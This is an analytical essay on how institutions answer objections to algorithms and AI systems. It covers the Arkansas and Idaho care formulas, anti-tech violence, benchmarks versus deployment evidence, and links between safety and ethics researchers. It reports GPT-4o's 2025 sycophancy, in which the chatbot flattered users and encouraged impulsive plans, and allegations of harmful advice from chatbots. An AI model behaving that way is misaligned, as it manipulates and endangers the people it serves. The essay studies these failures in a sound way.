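| Justifying the algorithm | An algorithm lowered British pupils' exam grades in 2020 | The prime minister called the system "robust" | The government dropped it within days |
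| Avoiding scrutiny | Idaho used a formula to set disabled people's care budgets | Called the formula a trade secret | The state agreed in 2017 to replace it |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate care at home | Made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted wider audits | The state replaced the algorithm in 2019 |

Only the charity's response targeted the objector's character. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) replaced its human helpline with the chatbot, Tessa, in May 2023. When a user reported that it gave harmful advice, a vice-president accused her of fabricating the story. The association acknowledged the problem only after public scrutiny and further evidence, and suspended Tessa in June. Anyone at NEDA could have checked her report by typing the same questions into the chatbot, which would have harmed the association less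 than accusing her did.

Institutions can use the other five responses to avoid an objection without insulting anyone, and Arkansas used several of them in one dispute. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled and elderly people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Nearly half of recipients lost substantial amounts of care. Officials called the algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors and pointed out that some people had gained hours. When recipients sued, the state argued that they first had to exhaust its appeals process, but the Arkansas Supreme Court disagreed.

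The lawsuit also forced the state to disclose how the algorithm worked, which the recipients could not have found out alone. The disclosure showed that the algorithm assigned too few hours and ignored some medical conditions. A federal court found that the state had violated due process, the right to fair procedures. In a 2023 settlement, the state agreed to pay damages and to explain any future cuts in detail. The recipients' objection was correct, but proving it took about seven years, during which some people presumably went without help to wash or eat.

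Pi and colleagues regard most of these responses as ways of evading accountability, but some could be honest. A supplier may not be responsible for how a customer uses its software, and an algorithm may be better than the people it replaces. The researchers accept that institutions are sometimes right to blame human operators. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after a false face-recognition match, and the police chief blamed poor investigative work. Relying on one match is poor work, but a department that gives investigators such software should expect some of them to do it. The chief's explanation is therefore also a reason to change how the department uses the software.

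### What helped objections succeed

Pi and colleagues found that five conditions influenced the outcome: whether people could trace a tangible harm to someone's decision, how much support and publicity the objectors had, what the institution would lose by changing and whether it had an alternative, whether anyone could enforce a ruling, and how the objectors framed the problem.

Four of the disputes ended within a year because several of these conditions held at once. The best example is the dispute over British exam grades in August 2020, when the exam regulator's algorithm lowered almost 40% of A-level grades, which decide university places. Pupils at state schools suffered most. Each pupil knew exactly what she had lost and who was responsible, and the government had a ready alternative in the grades that teachers had already submitted. NEDA could likewise switch off its chatbot, and Stanford's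 hospital could let people draw up its COVID-19 vaccination list after its algorithm had left front-line staff out of the first round.

The dispute over Idaho's formula shows that an institution can lose and still delay acting. Recipients sued in 2012 but could not examine the calculation because the state claimed it was a trade secret. They argued instead that the state had cut their budgets without giving them a meaningful chance to object, which they could prove without seeing the formula. This led to the 2017 settlement. But the state moved so slowly that a court held it in contempt in March 2025 and appointed an official to supervise the work, which was still incomplete in 2026.

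Enforcement also explains why two groups of objectors got different results, though both had documented the harm well and had allies. Authors who sued Anthropic in an American court for training models on pirated books won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion. European regulators fined Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million for misusing personal data, but the company has largely avoided paying because it has no offices or assets in the European Union.

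Objections to harm that had not yet happened were least successful when they also threatened something the institution cared about deeply. The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models attracted worldwide publicity but did not bring about a pause. Google kept a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government despite years of protest by its own staff, partly because the contract barred it from withdrawing. A man who went on hunger strike in 2025 to demand that Anthropic stop pursuing human-level AI got no reported reply in 30 days. Two of these three failed objections were about safety, so people who worry about catastrophic risk have experience of being ignored by institutions.

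However, objectors don't have to wait for harm. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019, after 26 organisations campaigned against a technology the city had not yet widely adopted. (Voters weakened the city's oversight of police surveillance in 2024.) Apple abandoned a plan to scan photographs on customers' devices for images of child abuse, and the town of Peculiar, Missouri, blocked a $1.5 billion data centre before anyone built it. But a city can give up cameras it doesn't have more easily than an AI company can stop training new models, because stopping would mean giving up its business.

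The researchers developed this account of success from the same cases it explains, so it was almost certain to fit them well. A proper test would use the five conditions to predict the outcomes of disputes that are still open.

### The objections nobody recorded

The 43 cases can't show how often institutions are right to dismiss an objection. Pi and colleagues used public sources, which favour dramatic disputes. Their two academic sources were studies of AI harms and of algorithms that institutions had discontinued, so many of the cases were included because something had already gone wrong. They had no comparison group of objections that proved mistaken. They present the study as exploratory and acknowledge that quieter disputes are missing.

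Selective press coverage could make critics of AI systems seem right far more often than they are. Suppose institutions receive 1,000 objections in a year, of which 100 are correct, and newspapers report 40 of the correct ones and 3 of the mistaken ones. A researcher who relies on the press will find that the critics were right in 40 cases out of 43. An institution that dismissed every objection would be right 90% of the time, but it would also ignore 100 real problems, so a high rate of correct dismissals isn't much of a defence.

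Two of the cases give some idea of what a comparison group might contain. In New Zealand, the health service ranked patients for surgery using a score that included ethnicity among other factors, to compensate for unequal care. Critics called it discriminatory. A review found the score ethically justifiable, but the service dropped it in 2024. That decision doesn't show that the critics were right, since that depends on one's view of fairness. In Missouri, legal aid groups warned that a new algorithm would wrongly deprive people of Medicaid services. An audit confirmed that it had systemic errors, and the state delayed its introduction. Fewer people have since lost coverage than first projected. The groups may have exaggerated, or the delay may have given the state time to fix the errors.

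The study excludes manifestos and academic criticism, the kind of public argument in which labels such as "Luddite" and "doomer" are most common. It therefore provides good evidence that institutions evade specific demands in several ways, but little evidence of how often they dismiss critics as a type.

### Property damage and "anti-tech extremism"

Some opponents of AI reject it indiscriminately, and a few have become violent. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) lists attacks in Europe and the United States between November 2025 and April 2026. Anarchists set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre at Meudon, near Paris. Another anarchist network claimed responsibility for an attack on power cables in Berlin that cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. In April someone shot at the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis, reportedly because of a planned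 data centre, and a man threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that protesters ransacked an AI lab in September. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that local officials in the United States were receiving threats and that police had arrested residents at public meetings.

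It is unclear how much this violence has grown. Lubrano points out that nobody keeps a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing databases list many of these attacks under other headings, such as anarchism. The Berlin network has been active since 2011, long before chatbots became a subject of widespread public debate.

Violence is also a poor guide to whether an objection is indiscriminate. The Meudon arsonists had a fairly specific grievance, accusing the data centre's owner of complicity in surveillance and in the war in Gaza. By contrast, a group called Anti-Tech Revolution wants to dismantle the whole technological system by legal and non-violent means, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The Meudon arson was a crime for the police to deal with, but anyone assessing the data centre should still consider the arsonists' reasons.

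People easily confuse peaceful protesters with violent ones. When anarchists attacked Tesla dealerships in several European cities in 2025, many others were protesting peacefully against Elon Musk's role in the American government, and Lubrano thinks the overlap blurred the difference between the two groups. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, reports that many organisations critical of AI have publicly rejected violence.

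American security agencies have begun to use the category "anti-tech extremism", which may include both principled objections and blanket resistance to AI. WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports by the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence offices. It calls the category "worryingly broad" in its summary, which appears in Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows*. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* reports that one counterterrorism office warned that protests against AI could lead to unrest or attacks on data centres.

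Gadget Review's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism* has an overstated title, but it accepts that the agencies have a real threat to investigate. It adds that reports of suspicious activity often flag ordinary conduct, such as taking photographs or attending a public meeting. Residents who fear that police will put them on file may stay at home, and a council could then mistake their absence for consent.

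Ignoring peaceful objections may contribute to political violence. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's *Beyond Misuse* (2026) argues that AI is creating social conditions that have historically preceded such violence, for instance by disrupting labour markets. He adds in Combs (2026), *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, that people who present AI as unstoppable can make others desperate. Lubrano cites research suggesting that when nobody can be held to account for an algorithm's harm, people turn their anger on visible individuals and buildings. An airline that blames its chatbot contributes to that problem in a small way. These arguments are plausible but so far theoretical, and nobody has shown that better answers to critics would have prevented any of these attacks.

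### Testing whether labels follow content

Researchers could test whether officials label critics for what they say or for who they are. Suppose 400 hospital managers each read one objection to a new system that decides which patients a doctor sees first. Half read that the supplier never tested the system on patients who speak little English, and half read that machines have no place in medicine. Within each half, the researchers randomly attribute the objection to a software engineer or a campaign group. They ask each manager whether the writer is "against technology" and whether the hospital should investigate.

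If managers respond to what a complaint says, they should apply the label "anti-technology" more often to the general complaint, whoever wrote it. If they respond to who wrote it, they will apply the label more often to the campaign group, even when the group names a fault that the hospital could check with one email to the supplier. Both could easily matter. Suppose 70% of managers apply the label to the group's general complaint and 50% to its specific one, compared with 40% and 10% for the engineer. Content would then make a difference, but half the managers would still dismiss the group as anti-technology for pointing out a gap in the testing.

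Neither Pi and colleagues nor the writers who argued about Newton's camps ran a test like this. An experiment would also need to be backed by evidence from real disputes, because managers may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. Researchers could collect written objections to planned AI systems, remove the names, and have readers judge how specific each one is. They could then compare these judgements with the words officials used in reply, and check two years later which objections had been correct.

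The experiment could also measure the effect of the attacks by having half the managers first read a news report about arson at a data centre. If they were then less willing than the other managers to investigate the untested system, the arsonists would have made it harder for a peaceful critic to get a fault fixed.

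## Whether tests of models capture what happens in deployment

A hospital manager who gets a complaint about a new AI system may answer that the system passed its tests. This is a good answer if the tests covered the fault in question, and the complaint then adds nothing. Otherwise, the complaint may be the only warning the hospital gets. How often each case occurs depends on what developers test and how much a system's behaviour changes once people use it.

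Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Benchmark scores are model-level evidence because they describe a model's outputs on those tasks. Deployment-level evidence comes from a system in use, with its interface, its users and the institution that runs it.

### Four levels of evidence

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that researchers often use benchmark scores to make claims about deployed systems that the scores can't support. They want anyone who calls a system aligned to say which of four levels the evidence comes from.

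The model level covers what training puts into a model. The response level covers single outputs for fixed inputs, such as whether an answer is true or follows an instruction. Most benchmarks work at this level. The interaction level covers longer exchanges, including whether the model asks about an unclear request, remembers what the user told it and helps the user check its answer. The deployment level covers the whole system as used in an organisation, including workflow, rules and supervision.

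Vishwarupe and colleagues write the behaviour of a deployed system as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*). *M* is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *S* is the scaffolding that developers build around the model, such as standing instructions, memory, search tools and screen layout. *C* is the context: who uses the system, what they use it for, and who supervises it.

Their example is a model that answers medical questions in two deployments. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone can't reveal this difference, because both deployments use the same model. The example shows that two deployments of one model can differ, but not how often they differ enough to matter.

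Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) made a related argument about misuse. A phishing email may just tell someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a developer could prevent such emails only by making the model refuse to write emails. Vishwarupe and colleagues are concerned with what the tester can't know about a deployment, and Narayanan and Kapoor with what the model can't know about it.

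### Sixteen benchmarks and 180 transcripts

To find out what benchmarks leave out, Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders examine 11 of them, and later five more. The coders independently scored each benchmark on eight aspects of interaction and deployment, from 0 (not measured) to 2 (explicitly measured). They gave the same score in 120 of 128 cases.

None of the 16 benchmarks measured verification support, which is whether a system helps its user check an answer, for instance by stating its assumptions. Only one scored above 0 for measuring whether users can control how the model reaches its answer, and it scored 1. TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, scored 0 on all eight aspects. The two highest-scoring benchmarks earned half the available points.

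Tests built from realistic data can still miss problems that appear in deployment. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million real conversations with chatbots but grades only one response per task. A model could do well on it and still forget what a user had said ten minutes earlier.

All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for verification support, but this result depends partly on how the researchers resolved disagreements. One coder thought that HELM, a large collection of tests, deserved a 1 because it includes measures of explanation. The researchers settled on 0, as they did in most borderline cases. Lower scores favour their thesis, although they call the policy conservative. Still, one weak exception in 16 would hardly change the conclusion. A more serious limit is that they examined only published benchmarks, and companies also test models privately.

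In a second study, Vishwarupe and colleagues tested whether scaffolding makes a difference. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of standing instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Two coders scored them without knowing which instructions the model had received. The table gives the average scores for verification support, from 0 to 2, on the 12 questions that left out something important.

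| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify the request first | Propose a plan first | Help the user check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Claude got full marks in all 12 transcripts when the instructions called for help with checking. The same instructions made no difference to GPT-4o's average. Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot, although its differences could be due to chance. A company that finds the instructions work well with Claude therefore can't assume they will work with another model.

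The GPT-4o result is odd, since GPT-4o had instructions to do almost exactly what the coders were scoring. In an example the researchers label as illustrative, GPT-4o follows these instructions by giving its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check its advice. In the blinded study, however, at most two of its 12 transcripts could have earned full marks. It would be worth repeating the test with more questions before drawing conclusions about GPT-4o.

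Claude's result also contradicts Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposed rule that evidence from one level sets an upper bound for claims about higher levels. Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot and 2.00 with better instructions, so a deployed system can do better than its model did on its own. People who object to a deployment because the underlying model tested badly could therefore be making the same mistake as a company that relies on good scores.

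The study involved no patients, clients or institutions, so it is evidence about interaction, not deployment. It also suggests that developers can learn a lot about scaffolding without waiting for objections, by testing a model and its instructions together in a laboratory. Reproducing *C* there will be much harder. For example, a nurse knows whether night-shift staff have time to check a recommendation, and no set of transcripts contains that information.

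### One model on two interfaces

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found a case in which the same version of a model behaved differently depending on how people accessed it. They asked commercial models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific support for a pseudo-scientific argument that migration and mixing weaken a population by eroding its genetic continuity. They did this through both the companies' websites and the interfaces developers use to connect models to their own software.

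In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 attempts on the website, explaining that a number would lend the argument scientific credibility. Through the developer interface, it gave a score of 25 in all 20 attempts. A researcher who used only the developer interface, as most do, would have concluded that this version never refused the request.

Models were sometimes less cautious on the website than through the developer interface. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average score of 15 through the developer interface and about 36 on the website. Grok 4.1 Fast gave about 75 through the developer interface, but on the website it answered 0 in 13 of 15 attempts and 40 and 42 in the others. The gap was tiny for several models. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 20.0 on one interface and 20.6 on the other.

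A website can also change without notice, so test results can be out of date within weeks. Grok 4's scores on the web ranged from 10 to 92 in late October 2025, but two weeks later they had settled between 70 and 75. Its scores through the developer interface had not changed. Scarso and colleagues found no official announcement of a change, although Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, had shared a post about new system prompts.

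The study covers one pseudo-scientific argument, and the researchers could not see why the interfaces differed. They set the developer interface to make outputs as predictable as possible, but website users don't control that setting. This difference may explain some of the extra variation on the web, but it is less likely to explain 15 refusals out of 15. It is also debatable whether refusing was better than answering 25, which at least showed the user that the argument had little support.

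### Three trials of AI tutors

A school board needs to know whether pupils will learn more, and interface tests can't show that. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that in controlled sessions, students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, gained as much from AI tutors as from human ones. But the researchers had arranged for the students to sit down with a tutor, while pupils in a school can ignore an AI tutor.

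Three large randomised trials of AI tutors in use, all reported in 2026, had very different findings. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, describes a trial in Sierra Leone. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low (*One Click Away*, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the tutor built into the Khan Academy practice website. At the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*) studied an assistant. The table gives results in standard deviations (SD).

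| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
| Product | Gemini's Guided Learning mode | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Study assistant based on GPT-4o |
| How students used it | In pairs, in lessons their teachers planned | Alone, during remedial sessions | If they wanted to |
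| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary remedial sessions, some with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Outcome | Maths test: +0.26 SD | Maths test: +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | Final grades: −0.37 SD |

The trial compared ordinary lessons with a package that included tablets or computers, work in pairs and lessons that teachers had designed around the software, so the last row does not rank three products. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average pupil in Sierra Leone to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most, and if that trend was steady, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. Google tested its own product, though it paid an outside company to write and run the exams.

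The Tennessee result may be weak evidence about AI tutoring, because pupils used the tutor so little. Nearly all of them tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, so ordinary practice could explain them. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the tutor well, but "most students don't use it that way". A benchmark of Khanmigo's explanations would not have shown how little pupils used it.

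The Maryland figure is the most alarming but also the least certain. It comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all the courses in the trial, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant. If it had harmed only those students, their grades would have had to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations on average to produce the overall drop, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%.

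So either the assistant affected students who never opened it, perhaps by changing how their instructors taught, or much of the drop had another cause. Instructors also set the grades, and with only 15 of them in each group, a few strict graders could make a large difference. Most instructors left the assistant in a mode that gives direct answers, and only two had it in tutoring mode at the end of the semester. The trial is therefore poor evidence about AI tutoring itself, but better evidence about what happens when a university adds an assistant to its course website and leaves busy instructors to set it up.

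These trials differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. To find out, researchers would need to keep the product the same and vary the setting, for example by giving half of a group of schools Khanmigo as it is and the other half Khanmigo with lessons planned around it. A teacher who objects that her pupils won't use a tutor properly is making a prediction about her own classroom, and the Tennessee trial gives the school a reason to take that prediction seriously.

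### Testers who felt that something was off

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

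OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision. The company had made several changes that each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to check their impression against. It released the update because of the favourable results from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

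The A/B test complicates the argument for deployment-level evidence because it involved real people using the product. Its weakness was what OpenAI measured. Someone who enjoys flattery will give it a thumbs-up, and the ratings could not show whether the flattery had done them any good. Vishwarupe and colleagues anticipate this problem when they argue that clicks and repeat visits show whether a system serves the company's goals, which may differ from the user's.

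The testers' unease was informative, but they did not name sycophancy as the fault, even though OpenAI had discussed it in GPT-4o for some time. Some were more concerned about tone and style. The episode shows that people can notice a fault before anyone has a way to measure it. But the testers were insiders whose job was to find problems, so it isn't evidence that the company ignored the public.

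How much weight the testers' objections deserved depends on how much more often they objected to bad updates than to good ones. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, but didn't report in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about the others. If they always complained, OpenAI had some excuse for going ahead. It has since promised to block releases based on such impressions even when the numbers look good.

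The withdrawal ended that version of the problem but could not undo the conversations people had already had. Kashmir Hill's newspaper article about people whose chatbot conversations had sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy and its harms. Individual stories like these can show which harms to look for, but not how common they are.

### Companion chatbots

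Warnings about companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants, predate the products. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot, in the 1960s and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he objected to using computers as psychotherapists however well they might perform, so his objection included no forecast that anyone could check.

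In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that people might trust a humanlike chatbot too much, tell it private things and become easier to manipulate. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that the app had no real age check and posed risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

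Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, became the best-known test of these concerns. Its founders had earlier built a chatbot at Google, but executives there declined to release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the executives had said at least once that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide that February. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots in a way that made him dependent on them and had failed to protect him when he talked about suicide. Other families brought similar cases.

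No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, but at that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if proven, would amount to a legal wrong. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so there was no trial. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The bankruptcy doesn't establish harm either, because legal costs, weak sales or competition can bankrupt a company whether or not its product hurt anyone.

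The Italian authority's warning concerned another company's app, but it closely matches the later allegations against Character.AI. The authority named the group at risk and the missing safeguard a year before Setzer died and 20 months before his mother sued. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats, which is the kind of restriction the authority had in mind. The company was under heavy legal and public pressure by then, so the decision doesn't prove that it had accepted the authority's argument.

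It is much less clear how much harm companion chatbots have caused overall. Millions of teenagers use chatbots, and some of them would have died by suicide even without them. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare similar teenagers who did and did not use companions over a long period. A benchmark can't replace that comparison. Testers can and should check how a chatbot responds to a single message about suicide, but the allegations concern months of daily conversation with a boy who had come to rely on the chatbot.

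### Warnings that proved wrong

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, an early language model, is one of the better-documented warnings that did not come true. In February 2019, the company declined to release the largest version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released that version in November, having seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller ones. The fear was reasonable, and has become more so as models have grown more capable.

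Many universities have warned that AI will undermine learning. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, tested whether this holds when instructors design the AI tools for their own classes. The trial covered 7,200 students in applied science and technology courses over three semesters. Instructors built practice tutors, coaching agents that answer with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers measured learning mainly with supervised paper exams, where students could not get help from AI.

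Exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations in a comparison of classes and by 0.32 in a comparison of students. Student satisfaction and participation did not measurably change. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect in the comparison of classes could be as small as 0.02. But a prediction that AI would damage learning in these courses would probably have been wrong.

Li and colleagues credit the result to the instructors' control over the tools. The Maryland trial suggests that control alone is not enough, since instructors there could choose the course materials and switch the assistant into tutoring mode, but few kept it in that mode. The instructors in the 19-university trial had agreed to design something themselves and had technical support from the researchers. They may have been more enthusiastic than most of their colleagues, in which case the result would be a poor guide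 to what would happen at a university that orders everyone to use AI.

The professors had reason to worry about AI. In some settings, students with unrestricted access to a chatbot have learned less, and Li and colleagues cite several such studies. But the professors were wrong to generalize from those settings to all others. Companies make the same mistake when they infer from a good benchmark score that a product will work in every school.

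### Dangers to look for before release

For some dangers, waiting for evidence from deployment would be reckless. If a new model can break into hospital networks, the first evidence might be a hospital that has lost its patient records. The developer can instead find out before release by having the model attack an isolated copy of a network. Patients and nurses could not have warned the developer, because they would have no way of knowing what an unreleased model can do.

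Hacking also suits model-level testing because the attacker chooses the setting. A benefits office needs to know how the model behaves with one set of scaffolding in one context, whereas a criminal can try hundreds of combinations and keep the one that works. The tester therefore looks for the worst behaviour that any realistic combination could produce, and one successful break-in shows that the model is capable of it.

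A failed break-in is much weaker evidence. The tester may have used poor instructions or given up too early, and someone else may do better. Claude's jump from 0.42 to 2.00 was on a harmless skill, but it shows how badly a tester could underestimate a model by trying only the plain version.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They recommend that red teams, who deliberately try to make a system do harm, focus on early warning of what attackers could do with it. They would rather have outsiders lead this work, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability may then have to admit to knowingly releasing it. They also recognise that some dangers don't depend on context. For example, it is wrong for a model to produce sexual images of children, whatever the user intends to do with them.

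In 2024, they thought that openly released models added little to the existing risk of people automatically finding flaws in software. Models have since become far better at finding such flaws, so that assessment is no longer reliable. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, takes the more sensible view that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that developers have to work out which is which.

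The case for testing first is strongest when a developer can't reverse a release. OpenAI needed about a day to return ChatGPT to its earlier version. If it had published the weights of the sycophantic model for anyone to download, it could not have recalled the copies.

For less dangerous systems, an institution can collect evidence from a small deployment before committing to a larger one. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked Liu to study the university's assistant before it reached all 40,000 students. The trial left many questions open, but it showed that most students ignored the assistant and that few instructors set it up as a tutor. The university could have missed both facts if it had tested only the quality of the assistant's answers.

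## Whether alignment researchers discount deployment objections

Alignment researchers design many of the tests that developers run before they release a model. They can't write a test for a fault that nobody has told them about, so it matters whether they listen to people who object to deployments. Many critics in AI ethics believe that alignment researchers discount these objections, but whether the critics are right depends heavily on what they mean by "discount".

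### Four things "discount" could mean

Suppose a nurses' association objects to a hospital's new AI system because night staff have no time to check its recommendations. An alignment researcher at the company that built the model might never read the objection. She might read it and decide it matters less than the risk of losing control of AI. She might think it is very important but leave it to hospital regulators, who know more about staffing. Or she might think there is a 5% chance that the nurses are right, although about half of their earlier objections to similar systems proved correct.

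Only the 5% estimate is an error in itself. Nobody can read everything, and specialists in every science leave most problems to other people. A researcher who considers the night shift less important than human extinction may have her priorities wrong, but she could still have judged the nurses' claim accurately.

| What the researcher does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Doesn't read the objection | Few citations or joint projects, and poor answers when someone asks what the critics have said |
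| Reads it and rates it unimportant | Low rankings from researchers who can describe the objection accurately |
| Leaves it to others | Researchers who fund or support the work but do something else themselves |
| Gives it less weight than its record warrants | Forecasts about specific objections that prove too low once the outcomes are known |

A researcher's otherwise harmless ignorance can become an error when she makes a claim that depends on what she hasn't read. If she tells the hospital that the system is safe without having read the nurses' objection, she in effect gives it no weight. Her ignorance would matter much less if she were writing a paper on how neural networks store facts.

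### Who works with whom

The best data concern how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. Among pairs of safety or ethics researchers who had written a paper together, 83.1% were in the same group. If these researchers had chosen their co-authors at random, the figure would have been about half.

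So the two camps really are separate, but the figure seems to leave out everyone who has a foot in both. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, Roytburg and Miller classified 27% as purely safety, 22% as purely ethics and 51% as mixed. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay within their own camp. These figures produce an overall 83.1% if links to mixed authors don't count. (The overall figure is higher than either of the others because a link between the camps counts against both of them but appears only once in the total.)

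The mixed group may be too large. The researchers assigned papers to camps by searching for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and the safety list includes the ordinary words "testing" and "validation". An ethics researcher who validated a method for detecting bias could therefore be counted as mixed without having worked on safety.

Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also matched 41% and 56% of papers that didn't belong. To remove these, the researchers had a language model read titles and abstracts. Two people who checked 120 of its decisions agreed with it closely. This is good evidence that the 6,442 papers belong in the collection, but weaker evidence that each is in the right camp, because the camp labels still came from the keywords.

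The study's most striking claim is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but its detailed results are about authors. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher who have never worked together can be linked by a chain of co-authors. For example, the safety researcher wrote a paper with Ben, who wrote one with Carla, who wrote one with the ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the camps.

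This concentration need not mean the connections are fragile, since a few big airports also lie on most of the shortest routes between small towns. To test whether the division into camps explained it, Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The best-connected 5% still appeared on 86.4% of the chains, so nearly all of the concentration comes from how researchers in general collaborate.

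Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, fewer than the 21.5% that random labels would produce. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics authors are slightly further from each other than from safety authors.

Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact, since most researchers read the work of far more people than they write with. The study covers only conference proceedings, but alignment researchers publish much of their work as preprints, company reports and forum posts.

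### Who mentions whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, came closer to measuring whether the camps read each other. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from the work of 35 labs and individual researchers, including preprints.

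A language model then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh called a paper "disengaged" if it scored below 3 on both, and 95.4% of papers did. The table compares the two fields.

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | About 75% | About 60% |
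| Reject the other field's framing | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Put both fields' concerns side by side without much engagement | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Engage with the other field and work on a shared problem | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Safety and ethics researchers neglect each other's work, but safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety. Most of these mentions are superficial, and about a third of all safety papers refer to ethics only in passing.

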